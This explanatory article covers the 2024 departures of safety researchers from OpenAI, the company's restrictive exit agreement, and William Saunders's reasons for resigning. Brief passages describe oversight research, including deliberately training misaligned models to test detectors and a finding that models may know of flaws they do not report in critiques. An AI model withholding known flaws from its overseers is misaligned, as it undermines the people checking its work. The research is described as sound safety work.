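# The departures of safety-minded staff from OpenAI in spring 2024

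## OpenAI's safety staff and who left between February and May 2024

Between February and May 2024, several employees who worked on the safety or governance of advanced artificial intelligence left OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Most resigned, and the company dismissed two. The most senior were Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, which is research on making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo and Gretchen Krueger are the best known of the rest.

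The departures were significant because of OpenAI's stated mission. Fortune (2024) summarises the company's charter as a commitment to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a way that "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Some of the people who left had been looking for technical ways to control such systems, while others had been working out how the company and everyone else should prepare for them.

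### The teams

OpenAI announced its superalignment team on 5 July 2023, with Sutskever and Leike as joint heads. The team was to work on aligning systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave it four years to solve the core technical problems. The company pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement to the problem over those four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) the following May that it had never received anything close to that amount.

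Developers trained models such as ChatGPT partly on human judgements of their answers, which works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI argued that it needed a separate team because people would not be able to do this reliably for systems far more capable than themselves. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as able as a human one, and run it on vast amounts of computing power. To do this, it would use AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems, search models' behaviour and internal workings for signs of problems, and deliberately train badly aligned models to see whether the team's tests detected them. In *OpenAI*, a post on the departures, the blogger Zvi writes that the team had about 20 people in late 2023, citing an interview with Leike.

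Governance and policy research staff worked on what the company and society should do to prepare for AGI, while the superalignment team did technical research. Miles Brundage led a team doing this policy work until October 2024, when he too left, Fortune (2024) reported. Of those who left in the spring, Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe were on the AI governance team, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare, and Krueger was a policy researcher.

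Much of the remaining safety work at OpenAI concerned products already in use. It dealt with misuse of ChatGPT, disinformation, bias and overreliance on the chatbot, and OpenAI presented superalignment as an addition to it. Zvi remarks that this kind of safety work is easy to justify commercially. Customers notice when a chatbot misbehaves, but hardly anyone outside the company would notice a cut to research on systems that do not exist yet. OpenAI also set up a Preparedness team in late 2023, whose work fell somewhere between product safety and research on future systems. According to the newsletter Obsolete, its task was to track and reduce catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons.

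### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid". Sutskever, then a director, voted for the dismissal. Most of the staff threatened to leave, probably for Microsoft, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* reports that 738 of 770 employees signed a letter demanding that Altman and Brockman return. Altman was back within days, Sutskever apologised, and the safety-focused directors lost their seats. Helen Toner, a former director, later said that Altman had given the board misleading information about the company's safety standards (Lazzaro, 2024). A law firm's investigation cleared Altman, who rejoined the board in March 2024, but the firm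 produced no written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of *New Yorker* reporting.

Gizmodo checked an early copy of the staff letter, obtained by *The New York Times*, and did not find Leike, Saunders, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo or O'Keefe among its 702 signatures. All five had left OpenAI by the middle of May 2024. About three dozen more people signed after that copy circulated, and any of the five may have been among them, so their absence from the early copy shows at most that they hesitated to sign.

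### The two heads resign and their team ends

On 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and Leike followed within hours with a post that read "I resigned" (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*). Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Leike wrote on 17 May that he had long disagreed with the leadership about priorities, that his team had struggled for computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

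The superalignment team ended the same week, about ten months into its planned four years. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Bloomberg broke the news on 17 May. According to *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (Axios, 2024), OpenAI said that it was integrating the work more deeply with its research teams and that the change had begun "weeks ago". If so, the reorganisation started before the team's two heads announced their exits and cannot simply have been a response to them. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had "a lot more to do". In a longer reply, Altman and Brockman said that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns.

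### Chronology of the exits

Only some of the people who left gave an exact date. For others, the reported date is the day a newspaper or forum picked up the news. The column of reasons also needs to be read with care, because OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an exit agreement that barred them from criticising the company.

| Name | Team | Date of leaving | Date it became public | Resigned or dismissed | Reason stated at the time |
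|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Superalignment | 15 February 2024 | By mid-May, through his own forum post | Resigned | None ("No comment") |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment | Exact day not known | 11 April, apparently the date of the press report | Dismissed | Alleged leaking, from an unnamed source |
| Pavel Izmailov | Reasoning; earlier spent time on safety | Exact day not known | 11 April, apparently the date of the press report | Dismissed | Alleged leaking, from the same source |
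| Cullen O'Keefe | Governance | April 2024, day not known | By mid-May | Resigned, it appears | No complaint; wanted an "independent role" |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance | On or before 18 April | 18 April, when forum users noticed | Resigned | Lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI |
| Ilya Sutskever | Superalignment (joint head) | Last day not known | 14 May | Resigned | A project "very personally meaningful" to him |
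| Jan Leike | Superalignment (joint head) | 16 May (last day) | 14 May | Resigned | On 17 May: disagreement over priorities, too little computing power |
| Gretchen Krueger | Policy research | Gave notice 14 May; last day not known | 22 May | Resigned | Concerns about decision-making, accountability and transparency, among others |
| Ryan Lowe | Not clear; worked closely with Leike | Not known | By May 2024 | Not known | None |

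Saunders's departure date is the firmest of the early ones because he gave it himself. Posting on the forum LessWrong as William_S, he described three years of alignment work and said he had resigned on 15 February. He did not say so publicly until the spring. Someone replying to him wrote that Kokotajlo had quit "last month", which dates the reply to May, and Hetzner included Saunders in a list of leavers on 15 May. The delay misled the AI critic Gary Marcus, who wrote in a post that Hetzner reproduced that Saunders, Kokotajlo, Sutskever and Leike had all departed "over the last week or so". Saunders had left three months earlier.

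A chronology in the replies to Saunders's post needs checking before anyone relies on it. A reader probably wrote it, since it refers to Saunders in the third person, as "William_S". Its entry for him matches his own statement, and its entry for O'Keefe cites his LinkedIn profile and gives only the month. The date it gives for Kokotajlo, 18 April, is described there as the day users noticed that he had resigned. It also puts both Altman's removal and his reinstatement on 17 November 2023, although he returned some days later.

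The weakest entry in that chronology is OpenAI's firing of Aschenbrenner and Izmailov on 11 April, a date Zvi also gives. The original story, in The Information, relied on one person with knowledge of the situation and did not date the dismissals or establish what, if anything, the two men had leaked. The 11th seems to be the day the story came out, and the dismissals may have happened earlier. Gizmodo's *Leopold Aschenbrenner & Pavel Izmailov*, an entry in the outlet's running list of departures, gives only "April 2024". Aschenbrenner later denied sharing sensitive information, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

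The two governance researchers, Cullen O'Keefe and Daniel Kokotajlo, left in April, but the record doesn't give the exact days. Gizmodo's *Cullen O'Keefe* takes the month from his LinkedIn profile and says that he "appears to have resigned" after more than four years. Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* also gives April and quotes his reason for leaving from his LessWrong profile. The most precise date the record supports for Kokotajlo is Zvi's "on or before April 18".

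Krueger wrote that she had given notice on 14 May, the same day Sutskever and Leike announced their exits, and that she had made the decision independently, according to The Mainstream's *Policy researcher Gretchen Kruege exits OpenAI citing concerns overs transparency*. She announced her departure publicly on Wednesday 22 May; a short news item, *Another OpenAI departure signals safety concerns*, gives the weekday. Business Insider's *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024) is dated 23 May at 7:10 a.m. on its Indian site, which was still the evening of 22 May in the United States. Her posts called for better decision-making processes, accountability, transparency and policy enforcement, according to the extract in Harrison Dupré's *Another OpenAI Researcher Quits, Issuing Cryptic Warning* (2024).

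Leike's last day was 16 May, a date that the Milwaukee Independent also gives.

Lowe's departure is the hardest to date. In mid-May 2024, Zvi listed him among safety researchers who had left in the previous six months, adding only that he had "a few projects in the oven" and had praised Leike in public. Lowe could have left as early as November 2023, so he may have gone before Saunders.

### Who belongs on the list

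People who counted the departures at the time disagreed about what qualifies as safety work. Zvi started from a list by the journalist Shakeel Hashim and removed O'Keefe because he had worked on policy and legal questions. The Decoder, following a report in Vox, counted O'Keefe as a safety researcher. Zvi's rule is hard to apply consistently, because excluding policy work would also make Kokotajlo's place doubtful, and Zvi kept him. Including Krueger would raise the same question, but she announced her departure too late for any of these lists.

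Izmailov is a borderline case for another reason. The Information reported that he worked on reasoning research and had earlier spent some time on safety, while The Decoder described him as a member of the superalignment team. A commenter under the forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]* pointed out that four of the twelve people who wrote the team's paper on weak-to-strong generalization had since left OpenAI: Izmailov, Aschenbrenner, Leike and Sutskever. So Izmailov had done superalignment research, whatever his job was when OpenAI dismissed him.

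Zvi compares seven departures with a superalignment team of about 20, but Kokotajlo was not on that team and it is unclear whether Lowe was. Four of the people in the table certainly were, or five counting Izmailov. Losing them, a fifth to a quarter of the team including both heads, was serious even without the other departures.

Several managers outside research left in the same weeks, including Diane Yoon, vice president of people, and Chris Clark, head of nonprofit and strategic initiatives. Zvi took their exits as a sign of trouble beyond AI safety, but he quotes Zack Stein-Perlman, who thought them "not obviously safety-related". Stein-Perlman's reading seems better, since Zvi has no statement from Yoon or Clark about why they left.

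The February and May dates are also a matter of convenience, since safety-minded staff left both before and after them. The most visible earlier departures led to the founding of the rival company Anthropic in 2021 by Dario and Daniela Amodei and nine other former employees. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune that nearly half of the staff who had focused on long-term risks were gone. In September OpenAI created a mission alignment team to promote its stated mission, but it later also disbanded that team and moved the seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

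## The exit agreement and what leavers could say

Most of the people who left OpenAI in spring 2024 said little at first about why. One reason is that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and warned them that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. The Vox reporter Kelsey Piper (2024) made it public on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*.

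### How the agreement worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units (PPUs), claims on the company's future profits, up to a cap. Employees earned them over time, and units already earned were "vested". Piper explained in her second Vox article that staff at technology start-ups generally think of vested equity as theirs, much like salary already paid. At OpenAI it often made up most of a person's expected pay.

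The paperwork that people signed when they joined put a condition on this equity. Anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose even their vested units. In a general release, a departing employee normally gives up legal claims against the company, so a new recruit who noticed the condition had little reason to worry about it.

The release that OpenAI presented to people on their way out went much further. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, reproduces its main terms:

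- The employee had to keep the terms of the agreement confidential "now and forever", which included the fact that it restricted criticism.
- The employee could not make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation".
- The employee could not interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its staff, suppliers or investors, among others.
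- An employee who broke these promises was liable for all the damages OpenAI might suffer, with no upper limit.

Readers disagreed about how much the non-interference term covered. The post interpreted it as forbidding almost anything that might hurt OpenAI's business. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had been subject to one of the agreements, thought it was only meant to stop people from taking business relationships with them when they left. The non-disparagement clause mattered more for what leavers could say, because it applied even to criticism based on public information.

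People who signed still depended on OpenAI to turn their units into money. The company was private, so they could sell only at tender offers, which are company-run events where investors buy units. OpenAI had absolute discretion over who could take part. It had held three rounds by June 2024, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024), and former employees typically sold months after current ones. In at least two rounds, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of units, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. The exit papers also let former employees take part only if they complied with all applicable company policies, "as determined by OpenAI".

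### The choice for someone leaving

A hypothetical employee leaves with vested units worth $2 million and other savings of $350,000, so the units are about 85 percent of everything she owns. If she signs, she keeps them and can hope to sell some at the next tender offer, but she can never criticise OpenAI or explain why she doesn't. If she signs but criticises it anyway, OpenAI can sue her for damages. If she refuses to sign, the documents allow OpenAI to cancel her units after 60 days, leaving her with $350,000.

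Refusing would also give her only limited freedom to speak, because ordinary confidentiality obligations would still prevent her from disclosing most of what she had seen inside the company. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who heads research at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, made this point in a comment under the *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* post. The invented employee would therefore risk $2 million for the right to comment on things outsiders could already know. Even if she saw a one in ten chance that OpenAI would cancel the units, her expected loss would be $200,000.

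Vox reported that most people signed the exit agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and according to *OpenAI Exodus*, the equity he gave up was 85 percent of his family's net worth.

OpenAI also gave departing employees little time to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, although the separation letter allowed 60. One employee asked for another week, and a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". A week is very little time to find a lawyer and get useful advice on a long contract.

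After one man declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and told him instead that he would be shut out of future tender offers. If this happened to the invented employee, she would own $2 million of units that she couldn't sell. As long as OpenAI stayed private and paid nothing out on them, that would be nearly as bad as losing them.

### Piper's two articles

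Piper's first article came out on the day Jan Leike explained his resignation. People had been guessing for days about why he and Ilya Sutskever had left, and why former employees were so quiet. Piper had seen the exit agreement and offered it as the reason for their silence. After publication, an OpenAI spokesperson told her the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

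Altman replied on X on 18 May that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and never would, whether or not people signed. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and said he was embarrassed by it but had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019. He wrote that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay.

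For her article of 22 May, Piper checked these accounts against hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Three of them matter most.

| Document | Main terms | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | The employee must sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep vested units | Jason Kwon; Diane Yoon |
| Exit agreement | Lifelong non-disparagement and secrecy, in return for keeping vested equity | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
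| Incorporation documents of the company holding staff equity, 10 April 2023 | Vested units lapse without a release; OpenAI may reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero and decide who can sell | Sam Altman |

OpenAI offered only to let departing employees keep what they had already earned if they signed the exit agreement. Because this gave them nothing new in return for signing, some lawyers doubted that the contract was valid.

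### Testing Altman's reply

Altman's claim that OpenAI never took anyone's vested equity fits the published evidence, since neither Piper nor CNBC reported a case in which it had. But former employees were complaining about the threat, which could keep them quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. Vox also pointed out that OpenAI could bar someone from every tender offer and still say truthfully that it had not clawed back their equity. When Vox asked whether OpenAI had used this tactic or planned to, a spokesperson said only that former employees had been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". In June the company told CNBC that what people had signed on leaving made no difference either.

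It is harder to accept that Altman didn't know about the provision. He had signed the incorporation documents containing the clause that cancelled vested units after 60 days without a release 13 months earlier, and all three signatures on the signature page were his. A similar doubt applies to Kwon, because the separation letter he signed stated the 60-day condition in a single plain sentence.

The papers show that Altman had approved the power he said he had not known about, and company representatives were using it that same spring to press people to sign. They do not show that he lied, because a signature doesn't prove that someone read a document, and chief executives sign many long ones that lawyers have prepared. The most charitable reading is that he did not read, or did not remember, what he had signed. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without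 his knowledge, the company did not answer directly, and Kwon apologised for the distress it had caused.

### The release of former staff

On Thursday 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also said it would not enforce any non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms they had agreed to, CNBC reported. The company promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, and a spokesperson said OpenAI was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only now.

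The release did not cover people with mutual non-disparagement agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described it as covering "a majority" of past employees. Piper wrote in a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that this exception applied to Sutskever and probably to the leaders of Anthropic who had worked at OpenAI. If she is right, Sutskever, the most senior person to leave that spring, was still bound after OpenAI had released most of the others.

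Some of the people who received the notice were unsure what it allowed. One former employee, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, realised that the company had released him from the promise not to criticise it but not from the promise to keep the agreement secret. He asked the human resources department for permission to mention the agreement, and they gave it. Barnes noted that the original agreement required both parties to sign any change, so the legal force of an email from only one of them was unclear.

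It was also uncertain how many people OpenAI had contacted. The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, found only five who had publicly reported being released, and suggested that the company had not written to everyone. Piper disagreed, because about half a dozen people she had known before the release, and many others since, had confirmed to her that they were free. People who signed before 2019 did not always get the email, but those she knew of could get released by asking. Her evidence is better than the count of public statements, since many people would rather not draw attention to a dispute with a former employer.

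After the notice, it was still unclear who could sell their units. In late May one former employee asked OpenAI whether it would ever exclude people from tender offers or force them to sell their units at "fair market value". A document for Aestas, the company OpenAI set up to manage the sales, allowed OpenAI to buy out a former employee at fair market value whenever it chose. Former employees told CNBC that they had to send the US tax authority a form giving the fair market value as $0 each time they received units. OpenAI replied that it had never required a repurchase at $0.

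An employee who resigned in early June wrote in the company's internal chat that the exit terms had shocked him and that the leadership's responses had "completely broken" his trust. He asked Altman how anyone could trust him to develop AGI safely when he had failed at the more basic task of not threatening departing staff.

OpenAI gave up most of its remaining leverage later that month. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that current and former employees would have the same sales limit, people who had joined competitors could take part in the official tenders, and the company would not enforce the buyout clause. Current staff would still come first if people wanted to sell more units than investors had agreed to buy. Fortune (2024) reported that the next tender, in December, ran under the looser rules. OpenAI converted PPUs into standard equity when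 it restructured in October 2025, according to National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026).

### The complaint to the securities regulator

On 13 July 2024 *The Washington Post* broke the news that whistleblowers had formally complained about the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. A 1 July letter to the SEC's chair on behalf of one or more anonymous whistleblowers urged the agency to enforce its rules "swiftly and aggressively", in the words of the Associated Press article *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

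The legal argument was narrower than the public one. SEC Rule 21F-17(a) forbids impeding anyone from telling the agency's staff about a possible breach of securities law. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI whistleblowers file complaint with SEC on illegal NDAs* reports that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses contained no exemption for such reports. Even a complete victory on this point would have protected only people who reported to the regulator. In an open letter in June, current and former employees had asked for a right to tell the public about safety problems, which such a victory would not have given them.

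Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, took up the complaint in a letter to Altman on 1 August. He asked for copies of the revised agreements and for the number of requests OpenAI had received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024). The same day, Altman wrote on X that the company had "voided" the non-disparagement terms in May, along with the provisions allowing it to cancel vested equity (Portland Press Herald, 2024). He did not mention an exception that Kwon had described to a group of senators the day before, when he wrote that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual (NDTV, 2024).

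The complaint is an allegation, and the reports on it mention no SEC finding. The agency has since put less emphasis on enforcing the rule, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). But in May 2026 it still fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that let former staff take part in investigations but made them give up any whistleblower award (Morrison Foerster, *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026*, 2026). A clause can therefore break the rule even if it lets former staff speak to the agency.

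### Whether the terms were usual or enforceable

OpenAI's exit agreement was unusual in tying confidentiality and non-disparagement terms to equity that people had already earned. Confidentiality agreements are common at technology companies, and some also use non-disparagement clauses. Piper consulted four experts in employment and labour law. One of them, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, told Vox in a statement that the threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

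OpenAI's control over tender offers was more ordinary. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that the company seemed to be "playing hardball" but was far from alone in how it handled resales of private shares, since private companies usually keep a lot of discretion over them. His remarks were about share sales and do not justify cancelling vested units or linking sales to a promise of silence. Other lawyers thought OpenAI's different treatment of people who joined competitors would be hard to defend legally, especially in California.

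There were good reasons to doubt that a court would enforce the agreement. A lawyer argued in *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees* that contract law generally does not let one side spring new terms on the other, and requires each side to promise something in return. He argued that a recruit who agreed to sign a general release had not knowingly agreed to lifelong silence, and that OpenAI offered nothing for that silence except units the person had already earned. But he had not seen the contracts, and he warned that California law might change his analysis. Barnes had since received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

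Federal labour law also offered some protection. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board severely restricted non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, but its decision did not cover supervisors, as IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he's embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024) noted. Heads of research teams might therefore have had less protection than the people they managed.

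Even a contract that may be invalid can keep people quiet. A leaver who wanted to test the clause would have had to break it, wait for OpenAI to sue and pay for a defence, while the company decided whether they could sell their units. Barnes and Hilton both observed that OpenAI would have looked terrible suing a former safety researcher for reasonable criticism. But someone with a week to decide whether to sign could not count on the company caring about that.

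### How to read a leaver's silence

People with serious complaints often voice them, so silence from a former employee normally suggests that they had none. The exit agreement made silence weaker evidence, because it gave satisfied and unhappy leavers the same reason to keep quiet.

When an exit agreement discourages criticism, a leaver's silence is weak evidence of what they think. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 leavers are content and 100 have a grievance, and that 95 of the contented ones say nothing. With no agreement, perhaps 50 of the aggrieved would also say nothing, so about a third of the silent people would have a grievance. If the agreement raises that 50 to 90, nearly half of the silent people have a grievance, almost the same as the share among all 200.

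Silence doesn't point to a hidden grievance, because some people had other reasons for saying little. Barnes wrote in her comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that, as far as she could recall, fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. In her experience, researchers held back mainly because of ordinary confidentiality, because AI companies could make life harder for them or their colleagues, and because they wanted to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. Hilton added that most people aren't inclined to disparage a former employer anyway.

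The agreement does not explain every leaver's silence. Cullen O'Keefe was not subject to it, either because he didn't sign or because OpenAI never offered it to him, and he still left without a public complaint. Leike criticised the company on 17 May, six days before it released anyone from the agreement. He had left the day before, so he still had nearly all of his 60 days to sign, and there is no public record of whether he did. William Saunders answered "no comment", which could mean that he was bound by the agreement or that he preferred not to discuss his reasons.

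## William Saunders, who managed interpretability research

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI on 15 February 2024 but gave no public reason for nearly four months. Between June and September, he explained his resignation in podcasts, an essay and testimony to the US Senate.

### His work at OpenAI

Saunders has a master's degree in computer science from the University of Waterloo and worked at Google and the research organisation Ought before OpenAI, according to METR's *William Saunders*. He joined OpenAI's alignment team in 2021 and stayed when it became the superalignment team.

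Saunders started on scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult to check unaided. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to imitate human-written critiques of summaries. The models' critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that writers had planted in some summaries to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques and could use them to improve their own summaries. But the researchers also found signs that even large models may know about flaws that they can't or don't put into a critique, which is a serious limitation for people who rely on the critiques to find them.

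Saunders then moved to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A language model has internal features that become active in response to particular kinds of text, but there are too many for people to examine them all by hand. Saunders developed an idea from Nick Cammarata, another researcher, into a method in which one language model writes explanations of another's features. OpenAI published this work in May 2023.

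The company later promoted him to manage four people. They studied features in context, meaning what a feature contributes when the model processes a particular piece of text. Their work led to the transformer debugger, a tool for investigating why a model behaves as it does on a given input. OpenAI released it as open source on 12 March 2024, almost four weeks after Saunders left.

### A resignation without a reason

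Saunders announced his resignation in a forum post that spring but didn't say why he had left. When a reader asked what had prompted him to post at that moment, he replied, "No comment." The question was about the timing of the post, but it was natural to read his reply as a refusal to discuss the resignation too. Another reader asked whether he had signed a nondisclosure agreement on leaving and added that silence would probably mean yes. Gizmodo reported that it was unclear why he had resigned.

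Saunders later confirmed that he had received the exit agreement. But in his August essay, *Principles for the AGI Race*, he wrote that he had planned to leave mostly quietly anyway, to avoid causing problems for colleagues who still thought staying was worthwhile. The agreement may therefore explain less of his early silence than readers assumed.

It also can't have been a reason he resigned, because he discovered it as he was leaving. He wrote that it "broke my trust completely" and confirmed fears he already had. If anything, it seems to have made him more willing to speak.

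### The Titanic and the Apollo programme

Saunders gave one of his first interviews to the Center for Humane Technology's podcast. The episode, *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety* (2024), came out on 7 June, days after he and other AI company employees published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. In July, on Alex Kantrowitz's podcast, he gave his best-known explanation for resigning. He said he had sometimes asked himself whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo programme or the Titanic, and that he didn't want to end up working for "the Titanic of AI".

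In *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*, Tangermann reports Saunders's comparison of the Titanic with Apollo 13, which was about preparing for things to go wrong. People may have called the Titanic unsinkable, Saunders said, but it didn't have enough lifeboats, so many passengers died when it sank. Apollo 13 also went badly wrong, but NASA had enough redundancy, and could adapt well enough, to bring the crew home.

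Saunders's complaint was about what would happen if OpenAI's safeguards failed on a much more capable system. He didn't claim that the company's existing products were about to cause a disaster. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Scoop* that Saunders told him in August that current AI was not all that scary, but that future AI might be, and that nobody was prepared for it.

Tangermann objects that AGI is still theoretical and that the risks may never materialise. This doesn't refute Saunders, since precautions only help if they are in place beforehand. But the danger's likelihood and timing partly determine how much a company should give up for them, so his argument depends on his forecasts more than the analogy suggests.

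Business Insider pointed out that the Apollo programme had its own safety lapses. Saunders replied that no new technology could be free of risk, and that he wanted OpenAI to take "all possible reasonable steps" to prevent harm. One such step would be to delay new models to give researchers time to study their dangers, according to Windows Central's *A former OpenAI employee left*. The disasters he had in mind included large-scale cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons.

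In the interview, he criticised OpenAI's decisions about releases. He said OpenAI was on course to change the world, but that when it released things its priorities were "more like a product company". He also accused it of putting "newer, shinier products" first. That closely echoes Jan Leike's public statement of 17 May, and Leike had managed Saunders for much of his time at OpenAI, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) of the Senate hearing. The two men's complaints about products therefore shouldn't count as fully independent. Neither Tangermann nor Windows Central quotes Saunders naming a release he considered unsafe.

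### The dispute over releasing dangerous systems

Saunders was more specific in the essay he published on 30 August. He wrote that he had begun to see warning signs in how OpenAI's leaders made decisions about current models. He had proposed ideas to people in power and felt they ignored him.

Saunders's most detailed example is an internal discussion of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's scheme for grading how dangerous its models' capabilities are. The top level, "Critical", would include a system that could find and carry out attacks on all software, or one able to do AI research without human help. The first draft didn't specify whether OpenAI would release a system it knew was at this level. This disturbed Saunders, and it disturbed him more when a senior executive asked him, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to deploy one.

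Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should promise not to release systems at the Critical level, or at High, the level below, unless it first reduced the risk. The company made that promise, and Saunders gave it some credit.

He was still uncomfortable with who would apply the rule. A Safety Advisory Group would advise on whether a system was safe enough to deploy, but the chief executive was the main decision-maker and the group could be overruled. It was also unclear what part, if any, outsiders would play. Saunders later saw how the exit agreement could make this worse. OpenAI could dismiss a member of the group who disagreed, then press that person into signing away the right to tell the public or the government about the dispute. He said the rules allowed this, but he gave no example of it happening.

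The board crisis of November 2023 made Saunders trust OpenAI even less. He concluded that the old board couldn't govern the company and that its leadership wasn't acting in good faith. He resigned three months later.

Much of the essay is about when a person should leave a dangerous project. Saunders imagined himself as a physicist on the Manhattan Project and hoped he would have acted like Joseph Rotblat, who resigned once it was clear that Hitler would not get the bomb. He advised people to watch for signs that they could no longer uphold their principles, such as having information withheld from them, watching bad decisions go uncorrected, and seeing no way to hold leaders accountable. He thought the safest default in that situation was to leave.

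Someone who follows this advice will leave before anything terrible happens, perhaps long before. Saunders's resignation is therefore good evidence that he distrusted OpenAI's leadership, but weak evidence that he had seen it do something catastrophically dangerous.

Saunders wanted AI companies to include people with no money or power at stake when making their most dangerous decisions, and to have independent reviewers check the case for taking a risk. He also wanted them to write down in advance when they would stop racing their competitors. He accepted that an AI company wouldn't shut down, but thought it could stop trying to make its models more intelligent and work on making existing ones more reliable.

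Saunders had suggested that the benefits of a risky decision might need to be ten times the costs, to allow for miscalculation. A commenter under *Principles for the AGI Race* objected that such a margin would cripple many responsible developers. Saunders appears to have replied by dropping the figure and suggesting about 95 percent confidence that a decision would do more good than harm. Another commenter doubted that seeking approval from as many people as possible would help, because broad groups often settle on the lowest common denominator. Saunders appears to have conceded that he might have been too idealistic on this point, while still wanting companies to answer to more people.

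In Marcus's simpler summary, Saunders resigned because he no longer believed that OpenAI would honour its safety commitments. The two spoke while OpenAI was opposing a California AI safety bill, which Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo supported in an open letter. Saunders told Marcus that this opposition was typical of the company, which praised safety in public but resisted outside control.

### What he told the Senate

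On 17 September 2024 Saunders testified under oath to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said he had resigned from OpenAI because he "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI". His testimony included things he had seen at the company as well as inferences and forecasts.

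His most serious first-hand claim was that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's systems would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He didn't claim that anyone had done this, or say how long these periods were or whether OpenAI had since fixed the weaknesses. He was describing access that he could have abused himself, which makes the claim much stronger than a general complaint that the company neglected security. Under questioning, he added that OpenAI valued "research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt security measures that would slow its researchers.

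He also said that OpenAI would often promise customers a release date and only then decide how much safety work to do, and that office politics influenced the decision. He named no particular model. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who testified beside him, mentioned GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched the day before a Google event. She said people inside the company had raised concerns that it couldn't fully carry out its safety commitments in time. This supports his general point, but both of them had left before the launch, and Toner presented the concerns as something that had come out since she left the board.

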